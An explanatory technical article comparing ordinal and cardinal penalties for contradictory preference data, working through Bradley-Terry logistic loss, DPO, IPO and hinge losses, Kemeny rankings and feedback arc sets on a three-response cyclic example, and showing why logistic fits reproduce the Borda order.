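# Ordinal and cardinal penalties for preference disagreement: reward models, DPO and ranking-based alternatives compared

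## What does it mean for a reward to disagree with preference data?

Preference learning trains an AI system on judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers of language models use it because nobody can write down a formula for a clear or tactful answer, but most people can read two answers and pick one. The judgements often contradict one another, so any reward or ranking fitted to them will contradict some. Training methods penalise the model for each judgement it contradicts. A cardinal penalty grows with the gap between the two scores that the model has in the wrong order, whereas an ordinal penalty is the same for every contradicted judgement.

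The most familiar form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. First, developers fine-tune a language model to answer questions instead of merely continuing text. Second, they show annotators a prompt with two responses, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a reward model. The reward model, usually a copy of the same language model with a small extra layer, takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number. Training raises the number for the chosen response relative to the number for the rejected one. Third, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to a range of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A constraint keeps the policy close to its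 starting point, called the reference model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The trained policy still implies a reward for each response, equal to beta times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference model. Beta is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model.

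Either way, each response gets a scalar reward, which places all the responses to a prompt in a single order, but the comparisons in the preference data may not be consistent with any single order.

### Comparisons as arrows

A comparison is one judgement that a response is better than another response to the same prompt. Comparisons form a directed graph in which each response is a point and each comparison is an arrow, or arc, from the preferred response to the other. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses one arc per judgement, so two points can have many arcs between them, some in each direction.

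Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and annotators judge each pair ten times. They prefer A to B by 9 to 1, B to C by 7 to 3, and C to A by 6 to 4. Each judgement is an arc, so there are thirty in total. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically hold only one comparison of any two responses to a prompt, but this example uses ten to show how strongly each majority leans.

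The majority margin of one response over another is the number of judgements for it minus the number against. In the example, the majority margins are 8 for A over B, 4 for B over C and 2 for C over A. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is a Condorcet cycle. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. The example has none, because every response loses to one rival. A Condorcet winner can exist even when voters are quite divided. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, give a case with five voters and three alternatives in which one alternative beats each of its rivals by three votes to two.

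A violated comparison is a comparison that the learned scores or ranking put in the opposite order. If a reward model scores A above B, it violates the one judgement that went to B and respects the other nine. With three responses there are only six possible orders, so one can count the violations of each by hand:

| Order, best first | Violated, A against B | Violated, B against C | Violated, C against A | Total of 30 |
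|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 7 | 6 | 14 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| B, A, C | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 7 | 4 | 20 |

Arc counting adds a penalty of one for every violated comparison, regardless of the score gap (the difference between the scores a model gives the two responses). The order with the lowest total penalty is A, B, C, which violates 10 of the 30 comparisons. An order that respected all three majorities would violate only the 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 minority judgements, but the cycle makes such an order impossible. Every order must violate at least one majority, and each violated majority adds its margin to the total. The majority for C over A has the smallest margin, 2, which brings the total to 10.

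### Kemeny rankings and feedback arc sets

An order that violates the fewest comparisons is called a Kemeny ranking, after a voting rule that John Kemeny proposed in 1959. Voting theorists usually state the rule for ballots that rank every candidate. The Kemeny ranking is then the one with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the ballots, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. When a Condorcet winner exists, a Kemeny ranking always puts it first. It does so in the five-voter case of Lanctot and colleagues, with a total distance of 5.

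The definition also applies to preference data, where each comparison is a ballot that ranks only two options. A comparison's distance from a full ranking is 0 if the ranking agrees with it and 1 if not, so the total distance is the number of violated comparisons.

Computer scientists call the same problem the minimum feedback arc set problem. A feedback arc set is a set of arcs whose removal leaves a graph with no cycles, and the goal is to find one with as few arcs as possible. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (Karpinski and Schudy, 2010) introduces the problem with a chess tournament in which everybody plays everybody. The goal there is to find the ranking with the fewest upsets, where an upset is a win by the lower-ranked player.

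We can see that the two problems are the same by placing the responses in a row according to any ranking, with the best on the left. The violated comparisons are then the arcs that point left. If we delete them, every remaining arc points right, so no path can return to its starting point. The violated comparisons of any ranking therefore form a feedback arc set. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) uses this fact to clean up contradictory verdicts from AI judges.

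Conversely, deleting a minimum feedback arc set leaves a graph with no cycles, so we can order the responses with every remaining arc pointing right. This ordering violates no comparison outside the deleted set. The smallest number of violations therefore equals the size of a minimum feedback arc set. In the example, a minimum set consists of the single arc from B to A, the three from C to B and the six from C to A. The remaining twenty arcs form the largest subgraph without cycles.

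Karpinski and Schudy also treat a weighted version, in which each pair has an arc in each direction and the two weights add up to one. In the example, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.6 and 0.4. The weights that disagree with the order A, B, C add up to 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1, a tenth of the earlier count because each pair had ten judgements. Checking every order works for three responses but quickly becomes impractical as the number of responses grows. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known fast method solves every case.

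The number of violations depends on how the graph is drawn. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which trains language models on the verdicts of an AI judge, uses at most one arc between two responses and none for a tie. Reducing our example to one arc per majority in the same way would leave three arcs in a cycle, and removing any one of them would break it. The orders A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B would then tie at one violation each, and the 9 to 1 majority would count no more than the 6 to 4. With one arc per judgement, the count does reflect how many people hold each preference, but it doesn't reflect how far apart the model has scored the responses.

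### Three things called "cardinal"

The word "cardinal" can describe the data, the penalty or the output of preference learning, and a method can be cardinal in one respect and ordinal in another.

Preference data are ordinal if they record only which response someone preferred, and cardinal if they also record by how much. Annotators often report how strong their preference is. Lambert describes five-point and eight-point scales that run from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but the most common practice is to reduce these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. For Llama 2, Meta kept some of this information by requiring a larger score gap where annotators saw a larger difference. Meta dropped this requirement for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it.

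Whitfill and Slocum argue that rating scales are not properly cardinal, since a response rated 1 is not meaningfully five times less good than one rated 5. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to have one response replaced by another, over more than 25,000 pairs. One labeller would pay 6.34 to replace a response that did not address the question with a full answer about data structures. The figure was 0.13 for another pair, where both responses were accurate and one was more formal and informative. Data that recorded only which response was preferred would count one win for each pair, without showing this difference.

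A penalty is cardinal if it depends on the size of the score gap. Reward models and DPO both usually use a cardinal penalty, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(-g)), where g is the score gap in favour of the preferred response. Arc counting is ordinal because it depends only on the order of the scores. In their five-voter example, Lanctot and colleagues rate the alternatives 10, 20 and 30 and count 5 violations. Ratings of 1, 2 and 3, or of 1, 2 and 3,000, would give the same count if the order stayed the same.

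A reward model's output is cardinal if the sizes of the rewards matter and not only their order. They matter in RLHF, where two reward models can agree on every ranking and still produce noticeably different policies. The policy that best balances reward against closeness to the reference model gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/beta), where r is the reward and beta is the weight on closeness. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, a reward difference of beta makes the better one about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a difference of three times beta makes it about 20 times as likely.

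Dai and Fleisig (2024) observe in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that a voting rule picks winners from a fixed list of candidates, whereas a reward model must score responses that no annotator has seen. For example, the Kemeny ranking A, B, C contains no information about where a fourth response would go.

| Method | Data | Penalty | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | ordinal | cardinal | cardinal |
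| DPO | ordinal | cardinal | cardinal (implicit reward) |
| Willingness-to-pay training, Whitfill and Slocum | cardinal | cardinal | cardinal |
| Kemeny ranking | ordinal | ordinal | ordinal |

Standard reward modelling gets a cardinal output from ordinal data by assuming the Bradley-Terry model, in which people choose the better response more reliably when the difference in reward is larger. If that assumption holds, a 9 to 1 split in people's choices indicates a larger difference in reward than a 6 to 4 split.

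### Where contradictions come from

The most obvious source of disagreement is labelling noise, which arises when annotators lose concentration, misread unclear guidelines or click the wrong button. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for this kind of variation, which obscures a true label. It classes disagreement that stems from people's beliefs and experiences as "signal" that researchers should keep.

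Preferences can be unstable even within one person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated earlier comparisons after three days without seeing their previous answers. They agreed with their earlier answers in 68.0% of 75 cases. Agreement was 73.9% when they had originally called one response much better, and 58.6%, not far above chance, when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and a changed answer could be a slip or a real change of mind. Either way, the graph then has two opposite arcs between the same two points, and every ranking violates one of them.

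*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for a small group of careless annotators who might cause most of the disagreement and could be removed. It measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, relative to a random baseline. Most annotators' ratings varied less than the baseline, but the annotators were spread along a continuum, with no gap between good and bad ones.

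People also want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements behind two public datasets, MultiPref, with four annotators per pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. From reading samples, the researchers attributed over 75% of the disagreements to matters such as length, complexity or a prompt open to several readings, but their agreement with one another about the causes was moderate (a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). Expertise does not seem to remove the problem. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two domain experts on a MultiPref item disagree 50.1% of the time.

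Differences between people can produce a cycle in their combined preferences even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Finally, a single judge's measured preferences may not be transitive: someone can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Lambert lists this among the places where the theory behind reward functions can fail in practice. It can happen when the judge changes criteria from pair to pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built test data this way, picking triples of responses in which A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty or some other rating. These triples show how a cycle can arise, but they don't measure how often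 people's preferences form one.

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* asked a language model to choose between names and measured the inconsistency of this AI judge by the size of the minimum feedback arc set. For the two wordings of the question that produced the most inconsistency, the set contained about 28% of the arcs. The algorithm was approximate, so the true minimum could be somewhat lower.

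If the same ten people judged all three pairs in the running example, at least two of them chose in a circle, by mistake or otherwise. Any consistent order of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the three majority preferences, so ten people with consistent orders could supply at most 20 judgements on the majority side, and the example has 9 + 7 + 6 = 22. In RLHF, though, each annotator usually sees only a few of the responses. If different annotators judged each pair, the same totals could also come from people with consistent orders, depending on who happened to judge which pair.

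## How do reward-model and DPO losses charge for a violated comparison?

Reward-model training and DPO usually use the same logistic loss, which follows from the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose between two options. Reward-model training applies the loss to a reward model's scores, and DPO applies it to a language model's probabilities.

### From Bradley-Terry to the logistic loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a reward and turns any two rewards into a probability. If the rewards are r1 and r2, the chance that a person prefers the first response is

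e^(r1) / (e^(r1) + e^(r2)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r1) leaves 1 / (1 + e^(-g)), where g = r1 - r2 is the score gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the probability, because only the gap appears in the formula.

Training looks for the rewards that make the observed judgements most probable. If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single judgements. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a maximum into a minimum. Each comparison then adds

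-log(1 / (1 + e^(-g))) = log(1 + e^(-g))

to the total, which is the logistic loss. Here g is the gap in favour of the response that the annotator preferred, so it is negative when the model violates the comparison.

In the running example, nine judgements favoured A over B and one favoured B over A. The total loss for this pair alone is 9 log(1 + e^(-g)) + log(1 + e^g), where g is the gap in A's favour. The loss is lowest when the model's probability for A matches the observed share of 0.9, which happens at g = log 9, or about 2.2. The same calculation gives a gap of 0.85 for a 7 to 3 split and 0.41 for a 6 to 4 split.

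### From a reward to a policy

The third step of RLHF looks for a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference model. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the policy's probability of response y, ref(y) the reference model's probability and r(y) the reward. The quantity to maximise is

sum of p(y) r(y) - beta × sum of p(y) log(p(y) / ref(y)),

with both sums running over all possible responses. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

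Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write out the proof of which policy is best. Dividing by beta does not change the answer, and it lets us merge the two sums into one:

sum of p(y) log( ref(y) e^(r(y)/beta) / p(y) ).

The values ref(y) e^(r(y)/beta) are positive but do not add up to one. Let Z be their sum, and let best(y) = ref(y) e^(r(y)/beta) / Z, which is a proper probability distribution. The expression then equals

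log Z - sum of p(y) log(p(y) / best(y)).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum is the KL divergence between the policy and "best", which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The optimal policy is therefore "best".

Z is a sum over every possible response, which makes it expensive even to estimate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it by solving the formula for the reward:

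r(y) = beta log(best(y) / ref(y)) + beta log Z.

Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the gap is

g = beta log(p(w) / ref(w)) - beta log(p(l) / ref(l)).

The DPO loss is log(1 + e^(-g)) with this g. It contains only probabilities that can be computed from the two language models, so developers can train the policy on it directly. Rafailov and colleagues also show that the substitution does not limit which preferences or optimal policies the rewards can represent. Two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone, and DPO can represent one function from every group of reward functions related in this way.

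Azar and colleagues prove that if some finite set of rewards minimises the logistic loss, DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF with those rewards, even when people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Contradictory comparisons therefore affect both methods in the same way in theory, but neither reaches its exact optimum in practice.

### What four losses charge

The change of variables also works for other losses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat preference learning as binary classification, where the ideal penalty is the 0-1 count of wrong answers, which for comparisons is arc counting. They show that several popular methods replace this count with a smooth or piecewise-linear curve that is easier to minimise.

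One such curve is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 - g), which is zero once the gap reaches 1. Tang and colleagues trace it to support vector machines, an older classification method. *SLiC-HF* (2023) trained language models on human preferences with an existing method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). It applied the hinge loss to the policy's own log-probabilities and added a second term to keep the model near its starting point. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, describe a later version that divides by the reference model's probabilities, as DPO does. The table uses this version.

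Another is the squared loss of identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed as an alternative to DPO. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives this loss as (g - 1/2)^2 in units of implicit reward. Tang and colleagues use a target of 1 instead of 1/2, which changes the loss values but not the shape of the curve.

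| Score gap for the preferred response | -4 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 count (arc counting) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic (reward models, DPO) | 4.02 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | 20.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 12.25 |

A gap of 0 is a tie, not a reversed order, so it counts as 0 violations in the table. Some definitions count a tie as half a violation.

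Unlike the count, the other three losses also penalize some comparisons that the model orders correctly. The logistic loss is never zero, however large the gap. The hinge loss penalizes correct gaps below 1, so a gap of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.5. The squared loss is zero only at a gap of 1/2, and it is larger for a correct gap of 4 than for a violation with a gap of -1. A model can therefore lower any of these losses without changing the order of any pair.

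### A violation costs the score gap

The table compares a violated comparison with a satisfied one at the same distance. Under the logistic loss, a gap of -4 costs 4.02 and a gap of 4 costs 0.02, a difference of 4. Gaps of -1 and 1 differ by 1. In general, for any g,

log(1 + e^g) - log(1 + e^(-g)) = g.

This holds because the left side is the logarithm of (1 + e^g) / (1 + e^(-g)). The numerator equals e^g × (e^(-g) + 1), so the fraction is e^g, and its logarithm is g.

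Putting two responses the wrong way round therefore costs exactly the distance between them, where arc counting would charge 1. We can use this to split the total logistic loss into two parts:

- a charge of log(1 + e^(-|g|)) for every comparison, violated or not;
- an extra charge of |g| for every violated comparison.

Arc counting keeps only the extra penalty for a violation and replaces its size, |g|, with 1. This can reverse which of two outcomes is worse. For example, four violations with |g| = 0.5 add 2 to the logistic loss, while one violation with |g| = 3 adds 3. Arc counting gives these outcomes penalties of 4 and 1, respectively.

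The penalty on every comparison pushes the scores of the two responses apart. With only the extra penalty for violations, a model could reach zero loss by scoring every response the same. At the best gap for A and B, about 2.2, the penalty on each of the ten comparisons is about 0.105, or 1.05 in total, and the one violated comparison adds a further 2.2. A wider gap would reduce the 1.05 but increase the 2.2 by more.

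The hinge and squared losses are also cardinal. The squared loss is 2g higher for a violated comparison than for a satisfied one at the same distance. For the hinge loss, the difference is 2g up to a distance of 1 and 1 + g beyond it. Switching from DPO to IPO therefore doesn't bring the penalty closer to arc counting.

The gap comes from the model's scores and does not record how strongly the annotator felt. The loss on a single label can change during training while the label stays the same. A judgement for B over A has a loss of 0.69 when the model scores them equally, and 2.3 once other judgements have put A ahead by 2.2.

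In the formula that Lambert gives, Llama 2's loss accounts for preference strength by subtracting a number m from the reward gap before applying the logistic loss, with a larger m for a stronger preference. If annotators rated the two responses 5 and 2, m could be 3. The loss for a correct gap of 3 would then be 0.69 instead of 0.05, so training would push the model to widen the gap further.

### How strongly each comparison pulls

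Gradient descent changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the total loss fastest, and a comparison with a steeper loss slope has more influence on that direction. The next table gives each comparison's upward pull on its own gap, which is the negative of the loss's slope.

| Score gap for the preferred response | -4 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 count | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
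| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | 9 | 3 | 1 | -1 | -7 |

The 0-1 count is flat on both sides of its jump, so it gives gradient descent no direction. The logistic loss has a gradient of size 1 / (1 + e^g) with respect to the gap g, which equals the probability the model assigns to the opposite judgement. The gradient rises towards 1 as a violation gets worse, so a mislabelled pair at a gap of -20 has almost exactly the same gradient as one at -10. With some bounded, sigmoid-shaped losses, the gradient on such pairs shrinks towards zero instead. On a satisfied comparison, the logistic gradient falls towards zero but never reaches it.

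At the gap between A and B that minimizes the loss, each of the nine judgements for A pushes the gap wider with a strength of 0.1. The one judgement for B pushes it narrower with a strength of 0.9, nine times as much, so the two sides balance.

In DPO, g is beta times the difference in log-probabilities, so the pull on that difference is beta times the pull on g. A training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the pull sets the size of the step. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting, when the pull is the same for every pair whatever its gap. This is evidence that the pull should depend on the gap in some way, but it does not separate the benefit of weaker pulls on satisfied pairs from that of stronger pulls on violated ones.

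The hinge loss has a constant gradient with respect to the gap until the gap reaches 1, and zero gradient after that. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives this for the original SLiC loss, where past the threshold the rejected response gets no gradient and the preferred response gets only the gradient from the extra term. The squared loss has a gradient that grows without limit as a violation gets worse, so a few bad labels can have more influence under IPO than under DPO if the model has already moved far against them. Above a gap of 1/2, the squared loss's gradient reverses and shrinks the gap.

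### Why DPO can satisfy a comparison and still prefer the wrong response

DPO training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model. Every ratio p(y) / ref(y) is then 1, so every implicit reward is beta × log 1 = 0 and every gap is zero. Every comparison has a loss of 0.69 and a gradient of magnitude 0.5 with respect to the gap, whether or not the starting model already favours the preferred response. Early in training, a violated comparison has only slightly more loss than a satisfied one with a gap of the same size, because the difference equals the size of the gap and all the gaps are still small.

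An implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model, not how high it is. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.20, and training with beta = 0.1 moves these to 0.04 and 0.10. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × log 2 = 0.07 and 0.1 × log 0.5 = -0.07. The gap of 0.14 favors the preferred response, so the comparison counts as satisfied, even though the policy is still two and a half times as likely to write the rejected response.

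In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) calculate how low the loss on a comparison must fall before the policy makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. If the reference model makes the rejected response e^c times as likely as the preferred one, the loss must be no higher than log(1 + e^(-beta × c)). In the example, c is log 10, or 2.3, and the threshold is 0.58. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63, which is still above the threshold.

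Long responses can have much larger ratios, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (words or parts of words). With c = 50 and the same beta, the loss would have to fall to 0.007 before the order changed. The gap would then be 5, and the pull would have dropped from 0.5 to less than 0.01, so training slows down long before that point. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's order in practice.

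Even perfect training may leave the order unchanged. If a share a of people prefer w to l, the Bradley-Terry model holds and training reaches its optimum, Chen and colleagues show that the policy satisfies

p(w) / p(l) = ref(w) / ref(l) × (a / (1 - a))^(1/beta).

If a 9 to 1 majority prefers one response but the reference model makes the rejected response ten times as likely, the effect of the loss depends on beta. With beta = 1, the optimal policy's ratio of preferred to rejected probability is 1/10 × 9 = 0.9, so it still slightly favours the rejected response. With beta = 0.1, the ratio is 1/10 × 9^10, or about 350 million.

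Some of this is intended, since beta is meant to give the reference model some influence. Chen and colleagues still consider the order of the policy's own probabilities more important in practice, because users receive responses drawn from the policy, not from the ratio. A "violated comparison" in DPO can therefore mean one where the implicit rewards are in the wrong order or one where the policy's probabilities are. The logistic loss bases its penalty on the gap in implicit reward.

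### Comparisons that nobody contradicts

The 9 to 1 split has a finite best gap because the loss from the one judgement against A rises as the gap grows. If all ten judgements favoured A, the total loss would keep falling as the gap grew, without ever reaching a minimum.

A longer cycle can limit the gap between two scores, just as a judgement in the opposite direction can, because the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. But if an arrow from A to B belongs to no cycle, and the model can set each score freely, the gap between them grows without limit. To see why, take B and every response that can be reached from B by following arrows. No arrow leads out of this group, and A is not in it. Lowering all the scores in the group by the same amount therefore reduces the loss on the comparison between A and B without increasing the loss on any other.

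Preference datasets contain many comparisons with unanimous labels, because most pairs have only one label. Azar and colleagues point out that a small sample can look unanimous when people are not. If 80% of people would prefer A to B but the dataset has only one judgement of the pair, the recorded share preferring A is either 100% or 0%. There is a one in five chance that the label favours B, in which case training pushes the gap towards infinity in the wrong direction.

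For DPO, an infinite reward gap g makes the constraint that should keep the policy near the reference model ineffective. The optimal policy multiplies the reference ratio of two responses by e^(g/beta), which is infinite for any beta when g is infinite, so the rejected response gets zero probability. Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three options and three comparisons that formed a consistent order. After 18,000 training steps starting from equal probabilities, DPO put nearly all the probability on the top option at every beta they tried, while IPO stayed close to the starting point when beta was large. The experiment shows the mechanism clearly, but its setup is far from that of a language model, which shares parameters across prompts and usually stops training much earlier.

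Separately trained reward models have the same infinite optimum, but Azar and colleagues argue that this causes fewer problems because developers regularise the models and the models underfit the data. The policy then learns from finite rewards, so the constraint still limits it. Lambert notes that developers most commonly train reward models for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

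IPO changes the objective so that the optimum is finite. Under Bradley-Terry, a response's reward is its average log-odds of beating the alternatives, up to a constant. Log-odds have no upper limit and rise steeply near certainty, so going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of winning adds slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. IPO instead uses the average probability of winning, which lies between 0 and 1. The optimal policy is then proportional to ref(y) e^(win rate/beta), so no response can gain more than a factor of e^(1/beta) relative to another.

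The target of 1/2 in the squared loss follows from this objective. Each comparison enters the calculation twice, once from the side of the winner, with a target gap of 1, and once from the side of the loser, with a target of 0. The average of (g - 1)^2 and g^2 is (g - 1/2)^2 plus a constant. For a single pair on its own, the best gap is the winner's share of the judgements minus 1/2:

| Split of ten judgements | Best gap, logistic loss | Best gap, squared loss |
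|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 0.41 | 0.1 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 0.4 |
| 10 to 0 | infinite | 0.5 |

If two responses are equally likely at first and the preference between them is unanimous, IPO gives the preferred one a probability of 62% at beta = 1 and 99.3% at beta = 0.1. DPO gives it 100% at both.

The average win rate depends on which responses people compared. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO's explicit solution to separate the effect of this choice from the effect of the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that both DPO and IPO control the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but not either probability itself. If training made both responses a hundred times less likely, neither loss would change.

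The shape of the loss may not make much difference to the finished model. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with six losses, including the logistic, hinge and squared losses, and judged them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The losses reached similar peak performance at a similar distance from the starting model, although the squared loss did best at a lower beta than most of the others. Choosing a suitable beta seemed to matter more than choosing the loss. The comparison covered only one task and did not include arc counting.

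### Why an order does not fix a policy

Arc counting avoids infinite reward gaps because it ignores the size of gaps. This creates another problem for RLHF, because the optimal policy is proportional to ref(y) e^(r(y)/beta) and cannot be computed from the order of the responses alone. Suppose the reference model makes A, B and C equally likely and beta is 1. The three sets of rewards below put the responses in the same order, so they violate the same comparisons, but they lead to different policies.

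| Rewards for A, B, C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 49% | 44% | 7% |

Developers could remove the difference between the first two rows by adjusting beta, because dividing every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying beta by ten. Adjusting beta cannot turn the first row into the third, where B is almost as good as A. The policy depends on the relative sizes of the gaps, but arc counting provides only their signs.

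Training a policy on a Kemeny ranking would therefore require an extra rule for turning ranks into numbers. Equal spacing is one possibility, but it would put the same gap between adjacent options whether the majority was 9 to 1 or 6 to 4. The logistic loss derives the spacing from the comparisons, but that spacing is only as reliable as the Bradley-Terry assumption.

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so any two reward models that rank the responses the same way will select the same one.

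## What do the two penalties return on the same inconsistent comparisons?

On the running example, the two penalties return different orders. Arc counting gives A, B, C, which violates 10 of the 30 comparisons. The logistic loss gives A, C, B, which violates 14 and puts C above B, although annotators preferred B by 7 to 3. This happens because the logistic loss orders responses by total wins, regardless of opponent, when annotators compare every pair equally often.

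### The logistic fit matches win totals

Suppose a response w beats a response l. We can rewrite the logistic loss of that comparison as

log(1 + e^(-(r(w) - r(l)))) = log(e^(r(w)) + e^(r(l))) - r(w).

The logarithm on the right is the same whichever of the two responses won. Only the last term depends on the result, and over the whole dataset these terms add up to each response's reward times its number of wins, summed over all responses. Two datasets with the same number of comparisons for each pair and the same number of wins for each response therefore produce the same rewards, even if the wins came against different responses.

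At the minimum, the upward and downward pulls on each reward cancel. Let P be the probability that the model gives response i of winning a particular comparison. If i won that comparison, the pull on its reward is 1 - P upwards, and if i lost, it is P downwards. The pulls cancel when

sum of (1 - P) over the comparisons i won = sum of P over the comparisons i lost.

Moving every P to the right-hand side leaves

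number of wins = sum of P over all of i's comparisons.

The right-hand side is the number of wins the model expects, so the best rewards make each response's expected wins equal its observed wins.

In the running example, A won 13 of its 20 comparisons (9 against B and 4 against C), B won 8 (1 against A and 7 against C) and C won 9 (6 against A and 3 against B). If we fix the average reward at zero, the rewards that reproduce these totals are 0.41 for A, -0.28 for B and -0.14 for C.

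| Pair | Observed share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 67% |
| B over C | 70% | 47% |
| C over A | 60% | 37% |

The predicted win totals match the observed ones, but the predicted share for every pair is off by 23 percentage points. The model predicts too few wins for A against B and too many against C, and the two errors cancel in A's total. No set of rewards could match all three shares, because the three majorities form a cycle.

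If B and C must have equal scores, the best fit puts both 0.62 below A, which gives A a 65% chance against either one. From there, the comparisons between B and C pull B's score up by 7 × 0.5 - 3 × 0.5 = 2, and those between B and A pull it down by 9 × 0.35 - 1 × 0.65 = 2.5, so B falls. The two pulls on C are the same sizes but in the opposite directions, so C rises and B ends up below it.

B's heavy loss to A has no such effect under arc counting. B is below A in both orders, so the ten judgements on that pair add one violation whether B comes second or third. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, so the count changes by exactly the majority margin between the two neighbours, which is 4 for B over C. A majority therefore never prefers a response to the one directly above it in a Kemeny ranking.

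The logistic loss only slightly favours C over B, with a total of 19.85 at the minimum and 19.88 at the best tie between the two. If one of the three annotators who chose C over B had chosen B instead, B would have 9 wins and C 8, and the fitted order would be A, B, C.

A dataset without the cycle can give the same rewards. Suppose annotators preferred A to B by 7 to 3 and A to C by 6 to 4, and split evenly between B and C. The win totals for A, B and C are again 13, 8 and 9, so the rewards are again 0.41, -0.28 and -0.14. Here the fitted shares are all within four percentage points of the observed ones.

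### Why equal comparison counts give the Borda order

Suppose annotators compare every pair n times. For any number t, define

f(t) = n × sum over all responses k of 1 / (1 + e^(-(t - r(k)))).

If we set t to the reward of response i, the terms for the other responses add up to i's expected wins, which equal its observed wins. The term for i itself is n/2, because a response has an even chance against an equal. Therefore

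f(r(i)) = wins of i + n/2.

The function f is the same for every response and increases with t, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. Since every response takes part in the same number of comparisons, ordering them by wins is the same as ordering them by average win rate, which is the Borda order.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this result for reward learning, assuming unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results. Their proof also covers training with a penalty on large rewards, which keeps the rewards finite when some comparisons are unanimous. The penalty adds another increasing term to f, so the same argument applies.

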